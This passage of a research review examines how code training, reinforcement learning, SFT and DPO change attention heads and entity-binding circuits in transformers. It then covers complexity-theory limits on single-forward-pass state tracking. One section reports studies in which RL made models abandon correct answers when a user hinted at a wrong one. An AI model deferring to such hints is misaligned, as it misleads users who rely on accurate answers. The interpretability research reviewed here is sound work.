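In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a Transformer on small programs in which a variable can refer to another variable, with chains of up to four steps. Over a single training run, the model first guessed at random, then favoured assignments near the beginning of the program, and finally learned to follow the chain systematically. Here the higher score did come from a new algorithm, although the model had no earlier pretraining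 to build on.

Tang and colleagues suggest that ordinary language models may not learn to combine changes because texts about boxes name the objects directly, so a model can go back and collect the names. This can't be the whole explanation, since the swaps in Oh and Demberg's texts don't name any objects and the models still seemed to resolve them only when they answered. A single swap may be easy enough to resolve at that point.

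### What this means for training on code

Code training probably did not give Code Llama 13B an algorithm like the one Li and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues saw no sign of states building up across the model's layers. The circuit for added objects also resembles the static circuit in Llama-7B, which did not have this additional code training. At least some of the improvement therefore more likely comes from a stronger or wider version of the existing binding mechanism.

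The global removal shortcut probably didn't come from code training either. Tang and colleagues found signs of it in Llama 2 13B, the base model for Code Llama 13B, and in Mistral 7B. They describe both as having no code pretraining. They didn't find a clear effect in Llama 2 7B. The test measured only how removal changed the ranking of objects, so it doesn't show whether code training strengthened the tag or changed how later heads use it.

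The gain from code in the 70B models grew faster with the number of operations than small improvements at each step would predict. This is weaker evidence for a new algorithm than it seems, because a model that gathers information at the question doesn't carry out the operations one by one. More operations leave it with more competing objects and old pairs, so better selection could help more on longer sequences.

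Tang and colleagues examined only the 13B version of Code Llama in detail, so training could still have taught the 70B version to combine changes. But ordinary code is probably not ideal for teaching this, because most programs rarely state the current values of their variables, whereas Li and colleagues gave their models the correct state after every instruction. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models on records of interactive programming sessions and varied how often the records revealed the state. Transformers learned to track the state only when the records revealed it frequently.

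No published study appears to have compared the circuits of Llama 2 and Code Llama, or of a similar pair, on boxes whose contents change, so the mechanism behind the gain from training on code is unknown. Patching Code Llama 13B's activations into Llama 2 13B after an object is added, removed or moved would show whether the base model can use those activations and which of the three operations improved.

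## 2025 and 2026: what reinforcement learning changes in attention heads

No published study appears to have traced an entity-binding circuit through an RLVR stage. In recent research on these circuits, Tang and colleagues compared the heads that handle different kinds of sentence, and Oh and Demberg studied four finished instruction-tuned models. The nearest evidence therefore comes from studies of other abilities. Two concern how a model uses information in its prompt, which, like binding, depends on attention heads in a single forward pass. The rest concern mathematical reasoning, where the model writes a long answer, so they reveal less about what it can do in one pass.

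### Following the text or following memory

Suppose a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where the tower is. A model can follow the text and answer "Rome", or rely on what it learned in pretraining and answer "Paris". *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) calls following the text "grounding" and uses such conflicts to compare training methods.

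They trained nine versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five with GRPO, three with SFT and one with DPO. To test them, they collected 1,089 questions that the starting model answered correctly from memory, added a text with a different answer to each, and calculated:

update rate = answers that follow the text / (answers that follow the text + answers that follow memory)

They also looked for the heads responsible for this choice by disabling each of the model's 336 heads in turn, both in the starting model and in six of the trained ones. The right-hand column shows how many of the starting model's eight most important heads were still in the top eight after training.

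| Training | Update rate | Top heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% | |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 of 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt stresses evidence | 59.5% | 8 of 8 |
| GRPO, extra reward for citations | 56.3% | not tested |
| GRPO, extra reward for making use of the text | 57.7% | not tested |
| GRPO on conflicting texts, reward for following them | 56.6% | not tested |
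| SFT without conflicting texts | 58.3% | 7 of 8 |
| SFT on a broader mixture of texts | 60.2% | 7 of 8 |
| SFT, mostly on conflicting texts | 62.0% | 7 of 8 |
| DPO on conflicting texts | 64.6% | 7 of 8 |

GRPO hardly improved grounding. When Gupta and Gupta reran the two versions at the top of the table with different random seeds, the average gains were 0.6 and 1.7 points, neither clearly different from zero. DPO gained about nine points on these questions and far more on questions like those used in training, where the update rate rose from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent.

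GRPO's perfect overlap is weak evidence, because heads that produce a behaviour are unlikely to change if the behaviour doesn't. GRPO did raise the score on the task it rewarded, answering ordinary questions about a text, from 44.2 to 56.3, but the researchers didn't look for the heads behind that improvement. DPO's overlap of seven heads out of eight is more informative because the behaviour changed a lot. The missing head is probably not important, since SFT without conflicting texts also kept seven of the eight and improved little.

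A similar task that requires recalling facts from memory shared none of the eight heads, so the overlap isn't simply due to a few heads that matter for every task. Disabling the grounding heads reversed the model's preference on 84 per cent of the conflict items but on less than 1 per cent of the recall items.

However, eight heads are a small part of the model. Most of Llama-7B's binding heads also stayed in the circuit after arithmetic training, yet Goat lost more than half of its improvement when only those heads were running. Comparing the top eight heads can't show whether DPO similarly brought additional heads into use. To test this, Gupta and Gupta would have to run only the starting model's grounding heads inside the DPO model, as Prakash and colleagues did with the binding circuit.

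### A direction that existed before training

Gupta and Gupta also looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls the choice between text and memory. Before any training, they recorded the starting model's activations at the last token in layer 21 of 28 and calculated:

grounding direction = average when the model follows the text − average when it follows memory

The same calculation in four of the trained models gave almost the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.915 and 0.984, where 1 means identical. The direction also stayed nearly constant during DPO, although most of the improvement appeared in the first 160 of the 800 training steps.

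Subtracting this direction reduced grounding in the trained models. The DPO model followed the text in 42.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 70.1 per cent when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. In the model trained by SFT mostly on conflicting texts, the figures were 26.7 and 67.2 per cent. This is good evidence that the trained models still depend on something that existed before training.

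It is weaker evidence that training worked by strengthening that direction. The starting model followed the text 46.7 per cent of the time in a similar test, and subtracting the direction took the SFT model well below that rate. The subtraction evidently removes more than training added and would probably reduce grounding in the starting model too.

Adding the direction to the starting model is a better test of strengthening. At the highest strength that passed all the checks for side effects, this raised grounding from 46.7 to 56.9 per cent, while DPO reached 75.9 per cent on the same items:

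share of DPO's gain = (56.9 − 46.7) / (75.9 − 46.7) = 0.35

The single direction therefore reproduces about a third of the gain. The rest could come from adjusting the same direction differently for each prompt, which adding a constant vector can't do, or from changes the researchers didn't measure.

The starting model was already instruction-tuned. The heads and the direction existed before the additional training, but Gupta and Gupta don't claim that they existed after pretraining alone. The methods also differed in their data and amount of training, so the table compares whole training recipes, not just the GRPO, SFT and DPO algorithms.

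### Why GRPO did so little

Four of the five GRPO versions were trained on ordinary questions, where a model can earn the reward without having to choose the text over its memory. The fifth directly rewarded choosing the text, but still improved by less than one point.

A likely reason is that all eight attempts received the same reward on 61.3 per cent of the training items, so GRPO learned nothing from those items. Gupta and Gupta tried to fix this by using SFT on 200 examples before GRPO. The answer from the text then appeared at least once in the eight attempts for 45.3 per cent of items, up from 38.0 per cent, but the share of items with identical rewards stayed at about 62 per cent. GRPO then added only 0.1 points to the update rate.

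The experiment therefore shows only that these GRPO recipes failed. Gupta and Gupta cite other research in which reinforcement learning did improve grounding, using rewards that targeted the use of evidence. Binding could have the same problem, so training would have to use lists of a length that the model gets right only some of the time.

### Attention before and after an RL stage

Gupta and colleagues come closest to following a circuit through RLVR. They study models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, typically with a sentence from the user such as "I think the answer is B." They read the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters at the end of the prompt, before the model can write out any reasoning. If RL changes the result, it must have changed what happens in a forward pass.

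The study used two model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, that have public snapshots from successive stages of training. For each snapshot, it measured how much a hint raised the probability of the wrong option. This effect increased between the DPO stage and the final RL stage in 12 of 13 comparisons, so RL generally made the models easier to mislead.

To find the source of the increase, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the DPO and RL versions of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Both versions processed the same prompt, but in six middle layers each version's heads attended where the other version's heads had attended. All other computations used the version's own weights, including the values that the heads copied. The researchers then calculated how far the swap moved the effect of the hint:

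share moved = (effect after the swap − effect before it) / (effect in the other version − effect before it)

For example, if a hint raised the probability of the wrong option by 30 points in the DPO version and 40 points in the RL version, a swap that raised the DPO version's figure to 37 points would close 70 per cent of the gap. The actual swaps closed 61 to 73 per cent of the gap, in both families and in both directions. Most of the gap between the two versions therefore depends on where the heads in these layers attend.

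The controls support this, although in Tulu, swapping some random sets of layers worked just as well at first. These sets included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes on the hint's effect. Gupta and colleagues then tested 20 new random sets per family that excluded the most important layers, and none moved as much as 30 per cent of the difference.

RL also seems to have changed more than the heads that attend most strongly to the hinted letter. When the researchers adjusted attention in those heads alone, Tulu's behaviour didn't move towards the other version's, and OLMo's moved less than halfway. The six layers in the main experiment lie just below these heads and can change the information they receive. This resembles Goat, where better information about position helped later heads find the right object.

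In OLMo, swapping only the queries accounted for just over half of the difference, so RL had mostly changed the heads' queries. In Tulu, queries, keys and values each accounted for a third to a half. As with the patches from Goat into Llama-7B, the swaps can't show which weights training changed.

These results are strong evidence that an RL stage can change direct answers by changing attention, at least for this behaviour, but they don't show that RL always has this effect. Tulu-3-70B became no easier to mislead, but RL had changed its weights 45 times less than the 8B model's. Meta's instruction-tuned model followed hints less than Tulu-3-8B, though both started from the same base model.

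### Heads that work in only one format

About 200 ordinary assistant examples were enough to make a base model follow hints in chat format, and it seems to use existing heads to do so. Most base models already follow hints in plain text. In chat format, where the prompt marks the user's and assistant's turns, they rarely answer correctly, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change.

After this fine-tuning, the Llama-3.1-8B base model followed hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. To check that the hint-following used existing heads, the researchers took eight heads they had identified in Meta's tuned model and reset their outputs to what they were without the hint. This restored the correct answer in 54 to 73 per cent of cases where the hint had changed it. Resetting random heads restored it in at most 3 per cent. Even fine-tuning on 200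 examples of code produced a similar increase in hint-following, and the same eight heads accounted for about half of it.

Fine-tuning isn't necessary either. When the researchers put eight ordinary turns of dialogue before the question, the base model followed hints on 69 per cent of test items, up from 22 per cent. Writing the same text as plain questions and answers didn't increase the effect of the hint, so the chat format matters.

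The base model must already have had most of what it needed to follow hints in chat format, because two hundred examples would probably not be enough to build that mechanism and the base model could partly use it with a longer prompt. The heads were inactive in only one format, so a head that appears only in a tuned model's circuit isn't necessarily new.

### Heads that look new after reasoning training

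Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, concluded instead that reasoning training produces new, specialised attention heads. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on mathematical problems, once with SFT on written solutions and once with GRPO, and extracted a circuit every 100 steps.

During SFT, many heads joined the circuit, and most of them stayed until the end of training. About half had appeared by step 100. GRPO added far fewer heads, and these joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and then drops those that don't help.

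They also studied models that DeepSeek had produced by distillation, which is SFT on reasoning text written by a stronger model. These models' circuits kept about two thirds of the original heads and also included many new ones.

Whether the heads are really new depends on how Park and colleagues counted them. They counted a head as new if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's. To find each model's circuit, they compared two versions of a prompt that differed in how the answer began and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. They kept the highest-scoring connections and removed those below a threshold.

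A head that falls below this threshold may still have played a role in the original model. As in the earlier comparisons of circuits, a small change in score can move a head across the threshold, and repeated extractions can give different results.

Another problem is that the two models weren't given the same prompts. The original model's main prompt continued with an answer in its own style ("To determine the molecular ..."), and the comparison prompt used the reasoning model's style ("Okay, so I have this problem ..."). Park and colleagues reversed the two for the trained model. The circuits therefore show which heads support each model's way of beginning an answer. Some of the new heads may have been able to support the reasoning style before training, but the original model's circuit wouldn't necessarily include them.

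The paper's experiments suggest that at least some of the new heads were already active before training. In one test, the researchers took the heads that appeared after 100 steps of GRPO and halved their outputs in the original model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 13.3 to 3.3 per cent, while its score on another set of problems rose from 56 to 63. If these heads had done nothing before training, halving their outputs would have changed neither score.

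Another experiment used Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. The circuit without reasoning contained many heads that were missing from the circuit with reasoning. Since both circuits came from the same weights, a head can enter or leave a circuit without any training.

### Whether the new heads matter

Park and colleagues tested what the new heads contribute by disabling 5 to 10 heads at a time in the distilled models. They compared the new heads with heads found only in the original model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME and on problems from the AMC, an easier competition.

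| Heads disabled | 1.5B, AIME | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| New heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Original model's heads | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |
| General-knowledge heads | 0% | 0% | 50.0% | 79.5% |

The results don't show that the new heads are uniquely essential. In the 1.5B model, disabling them lowered the AIME score by the equivalent of one problem out of 30, and disabling the original model's heads lowered the AMC score more than disabling the new ones did. In the 7B model, all three interventions raised the AIME score.

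When Park and colleagues disabled about ten of the new heads after their own SFT, scores often fell close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because disabling the general-knowledge heads also reduced the smaller distilled model's scores to zero, so a collapse can mean that the model has stopped working altogether. Park and colleagues disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, which is more drastic than replacing them with an average. In a small pilot that used averages, disabling either the new or the original heads lowered accuracy from about 60 to about 50 per cent.

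The researchers acknowledge that these ablations show only what happens when heads are removed completely. They also describe GRPO more moderately than the title suggests, concluding that it mainly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways. They suggest that their findings differ from those of Prakash and colleagues because of the task and the kind of training. That may be right, but the two studies also used different methods to identify heads, which could explain much of the disagreement.

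### Evidence from steering and sampling

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the effects of reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. The base model generates the answer while its reasoning-trained counterpart runs alongside it. Whenever the two predict different next tokens, a classifier uses the trained model's activations to choose a kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and the researchers add a matching vector to the base model's activations. This recovered about 76 per cent of the difference in accuracy on average in four pairs where the reasoning model was trained with RL, but only 11 per cent in four pairs where it was distilled. The contrast held for models of the same size. On one set of problems, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent with guidance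 from its RL-trained counterpart, but only to 66 per cent with guidance from its distilled one, although both counterparts scored above 95 per cent.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches new ones. The RL result supports the idea that the steps already existed in the base model in some form. However, the base model had a lot of help, because the trained model determined when to intervene and which step to take, and the researchers had optimised the steering vectors to reproduce the trained model's next tokens. Steering affected only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens in the RL pairs, and choosing steps at random reduced the recovery to 20 to 28 per cent in the two pairs where they tested this. The conclusion about distillation is less certain, since the researchers acknowledge that better vectors might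 recover more.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model stops and tries another approach, often after writing "Wait". They ran the Llama-3.1-8B base model on reasoning text written by its distilled counterpart. To get a steering vector, they took the base model's average activation at tokens shortly before each backtrack and subtracted its overall average. Adding this vector made the distilled model backtrack more, but not the base model. A vector computed from the distilled model's activations pointed in a similar direction and didn't make the base model backtrack either. Training therefore seems to have taught the model a new response to information that the base model already represented. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, which was trained by distillation, so their result shows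 that fine-tuning can repurpose existing representations but isn't direct evidence about RL.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from a base model and all its RL snapshots, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the largest changes were in late layers. Features for formatting and the layout of steps strengthened, while features for the content of the problem weakened. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its accuracy from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent under strict grading, which required the expected answer format, compared with 17.5 per cent after RL. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored formatting,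 so short RL training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy ignoring formatting rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which suggests that longer training also improved the reasoning.

Du and colleagues then looked at 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, always choosing the most probable token, answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. With random sampling, the original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. It was right 23.5 per cent of the time on a single attempt and solved 78 per cent of the problems within eight. This supports the view that RL made correct solutions more likely instead of making them possible. But 29 fairly easy problems for one small model can't show that RL never adds a solution, and with longer training the model might have learned to solve harder problems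 that the original could not.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Park and colleagues compare lists of heads, while Venhoff and colleagues ask whether a base model can carry out a reasoning step with help. Both can be right about the same model, because training could add a head to a task's circuit even though the head could already do its job, as seems to have happened with many of the heads in Goat.

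Experiments that intervene in the base model are the most useful for deciding whether something existed before training. They show that, before the training in question, the models already had much of what they needed for grounding, following hints and taking reasoning steps. The lists of heads from Park and colleagues are weaker evidence because the circuits depend on a threshold and on different prompts. Their experiment on the original model also indicates that some of the supposedly new heads were already active.

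The studies agree more closely on the difference between RL and SFT on reasoning text. Park and colleagues found many lasting changes after SFT and fewer, less stable ones after GRPO. Venhoff and colleagues used a different method and found that distilled models were harder to reproduce with vectors from the base model than RL-trained models were. Imitating a stronger model plausibly requires larger changes, because its text may contain steps the student would rarely take, whereas RL reinforces text the student has already produced.

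SFT does not always have this effect. Gupta and Gupta used 1,500 examples to teach a model to choose between two short answers, and the most important heads hardly changed. Park and colleagues trained on long solutions to mathematical problems, which gave the model much more to learn. The kind of data may therefore explain the difference better than the training method.

The RL pattern wasn't universal either. When Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with GRPO, many more heads joined the circuit after 500 steps, which looked more like their SFT results. They suggest that this model needed to learn more because it was initially worse at mathematics. Most of the evidence that RL relies on existing abilities comes from Qwen models, which are relatively good at mathematics before RL, so it may not apply to tasks that the starting model can barely do.

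### What applies to binding

The evidence on grounding and hints is the most relevant to binding, because in both cases attention heads retrieve information from the prompt before the model writes an answer. If RL improves binding at all, this evidence makes it more likely that it does so by changing what existing heads attend to or the information they receive, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the improvement.

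Neither task requires the model to distinguish many similar pairs. In a grounding item, the model only chooses between the answer in the text and the one in its memory, and a hint names a single option. A model could become much better at relying on the text and still confuse the third box with the fourth. GRPO's failure to improve grounding and DPO's success at it are therefore equally weak evidence of whether each method would improve binding.

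The swaps between the DPO and RL versions show that RLVR can change a model's direct answers, not just what it writes. But the change they explain made the models worse, because the models paid more attention to misleading text. An RL stage could also harm binding if it increased attention to old values or neighbouring pairs. The behavioural evidence is too limited to tell whether this happens, since the survey that found OLMo-2's binding capacity unchanged throughout training was too coarse to detect a modest change.

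The finding about idle heads matters mainly for how researchers compare models. If they tested a base model and an RL-trained model on the boxes only in chat format, they might credit RL with a binding ability that the base model already shows in plain text. To avoid this when comparing training stages, they would need to keep the plain sentences of the original box items or give the base model worked examples.

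The backtracking result raises the possibility that RL leaves a model's binding IDs the same but changes how the model uses them. The experiments on Goat didn't find this; Llama-7B's later heads could use positions copied from Goat. After such a change, copying the RL-trained model's activations into the base model might not improve the score, even though the base model already had every ID. Researchers would have to test both the IDs and the heads that read them before concluding that RL had added something new.

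The test with 64 attempts doesn't carry over to direct answers about boxes at all. A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so an occasional correct solution is some evidence of ability. With seven boxes, a model that guessed at random among the objects would almost certainly name the right one at least once:

1 − (6/7)^64 = 0.99995

For binding, a measure such as K50 is more useful because it counts only accuracy above chance.

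## What no training can add to a single forward pass

Experiments on heads and activations show what a particular round of training changed. Complexity theory gives a limit on what a forward pass can compute, whatever the model's weights are. The limit comes from the fixed number of layers. A model with 32 layers carries out 32 rounds of computation to produce each token, whether the prompt has ten words or ten thousand, because each layer processes all the positions in parallel.

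In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this precise by comparing transformers with circuits in an older sense of the word. These circuits are networks of logic gates that turn input bits into output bits. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to an output, so it counts the steps that must happen one after another. A threshold gate checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by threshold circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows and whose number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

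Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. An attention head may sum over thousands of positions, but threshold circuits can add any number of values in constant depth, and the model computes a fixed number of such sums. The proof allows the model's numbers to have more bits as the prompt gets longer, enough to index any position in it. Real models are more restricted because they use a fixed number of bits. More precision wouldn't help, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical use.

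The proof doesn't cover a chain of thought, because each token the model writes becomes input to another forward pass. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore carry out up to 32,000 rounds in sequence. According to the summary in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025), *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) showed that two layers are enough to express any polynomial-size circuit if the number of written steps can also grow polynomially. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them.

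### A lookup and a series of permutations

Static binding doesn't need more depth as the list gets longer. Suppose a text lists a thousand boxes and asks about Box X. A circuit can compare X with all thousand labels at once, blank out every object whose label doesn't match, and merge what is left:

answer = OR over all pairs of (label = X AND object)

This lookup takes the same few steps for ten boxes as for a thousand. An attention head does something similar when its query matches one key among many. The circuit in Llama-7B needs extra steps because each object comes before its label, but the number of steps doesn't depend on the list's length either.

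*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives an example in which a text describes a long series of swaps among five balls in a row. What a swap does to a given ball depends on where the earlier swaps left it. The associative algorithm, which many of Li and colleagues' models seem to have learned, combines neighbouring changes, so a thousand swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers is fixed.

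NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve using two-input gates. Composing permutations of five objects is one of the hardest problems in this class, because a constant-depth method for it would provide one for every other problem in NC¹. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but this conjecture, written as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is unproven.

Many other long series are easier. To find out whether a light is on after a thousand instructions to flip the switch or leave it alone, a circuit only has to count the flips. Composing permutations of three or four objects is also in TC⁰, even though their order matters, because the problem can be broken down into a few stages that each need only counting. This breakdown is impossible for five or more objects.

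### Which box operations need serial steps

The boxes task can fall on either side of this line, depending on the wording. When every operation names the objects it affects ("Move the apple in Box F to Box Q"), an object is in a box if the latest statement that mentions both puts it there. A circuit can check every pair of object and box at the same time, and it can identify the latest statement by checking that no later one mentions the same pair. Neither check needs more depth when the text gets longer.

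This supports Tang and colleagues' suggestion that a model gains little from building up the state step by step when names are explicit. The rule also works when two boxes contain the same kind of object, a case that Code Llama 13B often got wrong. A fixed number of layers is enough to avoid that error, so better training could in principle remove it.

"Move the contents of Box F to Box Q" is different because the objects it affects depend on all the earlier operations. If a third box is empty, three such moves can swap the contents of F and Q. The contents of F go into the third box, those of Q go into F, and those of the third box go into Q. Seven boxes are enough for five objects and an empty box, so such a text can describe any series of permutations of five objects. Answering questions about such texts correctly at every length is therefore at least as hard as the permutation problem,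 and if the conjecture holds, no transformer can do it in one forward pass.

Merrill and colleagues use the same kind of translation for chess. They turn each permutation into a fixed series of moves that rearranges five pieces. Tracking a game is therefore just as hard if the notation gives only each move's starting and ending squares. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves an equivalent result for videos in which five or more objects change places.

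Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2024), in *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking*, tried to calculate how many layers a given text requires. If the longest chain of dependent changes has n steps, their formula is:

minimum number of layers = log₂(n + 1), rounded up

The formula counts dependent changes, not sentences, so a text can contain many operations and still need few layers. It assumes one layer can connect a state only to the states that directly produced it.

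To test the formula, they trained small transformers from random weights on three tasks. In one, the model followed chains of up to 15 references, which should take four layers. The other two were versions of the boxes task, scored by how often the model got every box's contents right.

| Layers | Chains of references | Boxes, objects mostly named | Boxes, "move the contents" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | | |
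| 2 | 77.6% | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 65.3% | 84.8% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 83.7% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 84.6% | 97.0% |

More layers helped on all three tasks, and the results for the chains fit the prediction well. The results for the boxes are harder to interpret, because the models did worse on the version that should need less depth. That version had up to 32 operations per text, while the other had between 1 and 31 and included many short texts. Fagnou and colleagues suspect that the long sequences slowed learning. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of naming the objects.

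They also changed the architecture. If A is the table of attention weights between positions, an ordinary layer follows one link at a time, while their modified layer computes the equivalent of

A + γA² + γ²A³ + …

with γ set to 0.9, so that it follows chains of any length. A network with one ordinary and one modified layer got 99.1 per cent of the "move the contents" texts right. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after every token, can compose permutations with a single layer, as Merrill and colleagues showed. The limit is therefore specific to certain architectures, including the ordinary transformer, and training alone doesn't change a model's architecture.

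### The ceiling of a task

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, apply the depth argument to models that have already been trained. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

ceiling = highest accuracy of any circuit with depth at most d and at most nˢ gates

Here n is the input length, and the circuit may use random numbers. The values of d and s must stay fixed as n grows. Otherwise, the ceiling would always be 100 per cent, because a large enough circuit could store the answers to all inputs of a given length. Static lookup has a ceiling of 100 per cent even when d and s are fixed.

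Their Necessity theorem concerns a model that has written a chain of thought. Before the model answers, researchers replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or the question repeated. For every transformer, however it was trained:

accuracy with the chain erased ≤ ceiling of the task

In the proof, the original chain has been thrown away, so the answer depends only on the question, the replacement text and one more forward pass. The whole computation is therefore a shallow circuit.

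Two related theorems describe the chain of thought. If a model scores above the ceiling, no shallow computation can produce chains like its own, even approximately. A chain with a fixed number of tokens therefore can't raise accuracy above the ceiling, however the model uses those tokens. Once the chain is finished, though, a shallow circuit can read the answer from it at least as accurately as the model does, so all the serial work happens while the model is writing the chain.

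The theorems are useful only for tasks with a known accuracy ceiling. He and colleagues mainly use the word problem for A5, the set of 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. The task is to work out the combined result of n of these permutations. They chose A5 over S5, the full set of 120 permutations, because S5 allows the parity shortcut that some of the permutation-trained models used. On S5, parity doubles a shallow circuit's accuracy from 1/120 to 1/60. A5 has no such shortcut, and its ceiling for long random sequences is essentially the guessing rate of 1/60, or 1.67 per cent.

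That figure depends on an unproven assumption, although the Necessity theorem doesn't. He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger form of TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, in which every family of shallow threshold circuits makes at least one mistake on A5 at every sufficiently large length. One mistake is a long way from guessing, and they close the gap by disguising the input. Each permutation gᵢ is combined with random permutations h:

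disguised gᵢ = hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ

When the disguised permutations are composed, each h cancels with its neighbouring inverse except at the two ends, so the true answer is easy to recover. The disguised sequence is completely random, so a circuit that did slightly better than guessing on random sequences would also do so on disguised versions of any particular sequence. Combining its results from many disguises would then give the right answer for every input, which contradicts the assumption.

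### Tests on small transformers

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from random weights. Some of the models learned to write the running result after every permutation, and these got every sequence right at lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced these written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48 and 1.88 per cent, the same as guessing.

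They also tested reinforcement learning on four-layer models with sequences of 32 permutations. After 3,000 steps of supervised training on chains, the models had 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, RLOO or PPO. The reward depended only on the final answer. The models ended up 71 to 80 per cent accurate with their chains and 1.4 to 1.9 per cent accurate without them. In an earlier experiment, supervised training had already brought accuracy to 100 per cent, so every answer earned the same reward and reinforcement learning changed nothing.

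These results are consistent with the theorem, but they aren't strong evidence that depth caused the drop. Accuracy also fell to the guessing rate on two control tasks that have 60 possible answers and a ceiling of 100 per cent. A model trained to copy the last line of its notes will fail without them, even if another model could solve the task directly.

The experiments on models without a chain of thought are more informative. He and colleagues gave these models the correct running result as a target at every position and measured how far into a sequence they stayed at least 90 per cent accurate. Models with two layers tracked about 8 permutations, those with four tracked about 30 and those with eight tracked about 110, although the last figure may be too low because the longest sequences in this comparison had 128 permutations. Fagnou and colleagues' formula allows only 3 steps for two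 layers and 15 for four, so a layer can evidently combine more than two neighbouring steps.

A four-layer model without a chain therefore has enough depth for most or all of a 32-step sequence, and its accuracy collapsed only at length 64. The reinforcement learning experiment used four layers and 32 steps, so the number of layers didn't force the models to fail without their chains. They had learned to rely on the chain, and a reward for the final answer did not discourage this.

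The training signal strongly affected the results. When the final answer was the only target, models without a chain learned essentially nothing on any of the four permutation and control tasks, even though one task only required adding eight numbers and taking the remainder after division by 60. On another task, models with targets at every position reached only 25 per cent accuracy at length 128, although a shallow circuit can solve it perfectly.

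The chains also had to be in the right form. Models that wrote down only every second running result stayed at the guessing rate, though one forward pass can easily combine two permutations. This failure more likely came from a difficulty in training. He and colleagues treat it as evidence that the chain must grow with the input, but a chain half as long as the input also grows with it.

The researchers found a similar result when they described the A5 problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. When the problem had four rotations to combine, the largest model scored 62 per cent after writing a chain, but no model scored above 3 per cent without one. Four steps are too few for depth to be the obstacle. Results on the two control tasks were about the same. Erasing the chain also lowered accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, but the ceilings of those benchmarks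 are unknown.

### What reinforcement learning can still improve

For long texts about swaps or "move the contents", reinforcement learning can help only by improving what the model writes. If the conjecture holds, every transformer has a length beyond which its direct answers fail on some of these texts, and on random A5 sequences they eventually become no better than guesses. A different reward or more training may bring a model closer to its limit but can't raise it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also uses the TC⁰ limit for models without a chain of thought.

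The theory doesn't give that length for any particular model. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve short versions of a problem outside TC⁰. The claim by He and colleagues that training can never produce a model that keeps its accuracy without reasoning is therefore too broad for a task of fixed length. Their own eight-layer model answered 89 per cent of the A5 sequences of length 64 correctly without writing anything before its answer.

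Entity-tracking tests are much shorter. Kim and colleagues used at most twelve operations, and twelve "move the contents" operations amount to only four swaps. Combining 100 permutations takes about seven layers in principle, and even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights that Gupta and Gupta trained with GRPO has 28. gemma-4-26b often fails after only three or four swaps, more likely because of what it has learned than because of its depth.

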